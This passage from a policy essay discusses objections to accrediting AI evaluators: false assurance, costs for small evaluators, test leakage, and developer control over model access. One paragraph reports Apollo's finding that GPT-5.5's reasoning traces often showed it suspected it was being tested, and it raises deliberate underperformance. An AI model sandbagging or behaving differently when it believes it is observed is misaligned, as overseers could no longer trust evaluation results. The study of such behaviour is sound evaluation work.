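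ISO/IEC 17025 leaves some room for change because it lets laboratories validate their own methods. An assessor could accept a new way of measuring reliability if the evaluator had good evidence for it. The objection is still strong for evaluations of a model's tendencies, because assessors have no agreed method to compare them with. It is weak for checking whether a harness counts timeouts as its documentation says, because that check will make sense whatever researchers decide to measure. A public body could start with such checks and leave accreditation for later.

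### False assurance

People may read "accredited" as a guarantee that a model is safe. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* warns that a single test can't verify an AI system, because a model that passed last month may behave differently today. This misreading matters more when a decision depends on the result, and CDT (2025) notes that assessments against defined standards can lead directly to action, including deciding whether a product may enter a market.

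Liability could narrow what evaluators are willing to report. *Independent evaluations*, from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, cites a suggestion that audits should stay close to yes-or-no questions if auditors could be liable for false assurance. An evaluator might then certify that a model scored above 80% on a named benchmark but avoid commenting on the benchmark's quality. The statement would be accurate, but a reader might be more reassured by it than the evaluator intended.

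An accredited report could make its scope clear by naming the benchmark, the harness version and the claim tested, and by listing important questions that the evaluator did not examine. But a news story or sales brochure may omit those details, just as some people cite NIST's forensic tests without the version number. The accreditation body could at least publish the scope and the evaluator's failed tests where anyone can search them.

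### Small evaluators

Accreditation costs more per evaluation for organisations that do few of them. If preparing for it cost $60,000 a year, an organisation that did 60 evaluations would pay $1,000 for each, while one that did three would pay $20,000. Academic groups and specialists in less common languages might drop out, leaving a few large evaluators that all use similar methods.

The International Network acknowledges that third-party evaluators often have limited resources, but does not say which of its recommendations they should prioritise. Free test kits and shared validation records would reduce their costs considerably. Governments could also require accreditation only for evaluations used to decide whether a company may release a model, and accept published records for research. This answers only part of the objection, because small groups would still lose access to the most important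 work unless someone subsidised their accreditation.

### Leaked test material

Secret tests lose much of their value if a developer sees them. NIST protects AITE's data and models as controlled unclassified information, the US government's category for sensitive material that is not classified. An accreditation scheme would spread test material across more organisations, which would increase the risk of a leak.

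Harness tests need less secrecy than model tests. The server described above could use a public benchmark, because only the pattern of right answers, wrong answers and timeouts would be secret. The server could choose a new pattern for every run.

Replies with expert grades need protection, which makes mistakes in them harder to find. Ansari and colleagues found many wrong or ambiguous questions in physics benchmarks because they could read the questions. A public body could publish each set of graded replies after a year or two and replace it with a new one. Outsiders could then look for errors, though too late to help anyone who had already relied on the set.

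### Access to the models

An evaluator needs a developer's permission to study an unreleased model, and may worry that it will lose the next contract if its report is unfavourable. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but that people question the field's independence. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* argues that companies should hand the measurements to third-party auditors, as other high-stakes industries have done.

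A developer can still influence a test that someone else runs. OpenAI advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models and asks them to include a baseline run with Codex, its own scaffold. This is technically reasonable, but it lets the company under evaluation choose some of the test equipment. An evaluator could address this by also running its own scaffold and publishing both scores.

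Since GPT-5, OpenAI has also given METR and another evaluator, Apollo, access to models' reasoning traces, which can change how a reader interprets a result. Apollo saw little sign in GPT-5.5's answers that the model was deliberately underperforming. But in 52% of the relevant samples, the traces showed at least moderate signs that the model suspected it was being tested, which Apollo could not have reported from the answers alone.

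ISO/IEC 17025 would require an accredited evaluator to identify such pressures and show how it reduces them, but the standard gives the evaluator no right to see a model. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) reports that key AI companies had committed by September 2026 to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, but companies can withdraw these voluntary commitments. Speakers at a 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* called for stronger legal and technical protection for evaluators. Accreditation might help evaluators negotiate access, because a developer would find it harder to refuse by questioning their competence.

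An evaluator can test the harness itself with scripted replies before any developer has agreed to share a model, and can publish the result without asking permission.
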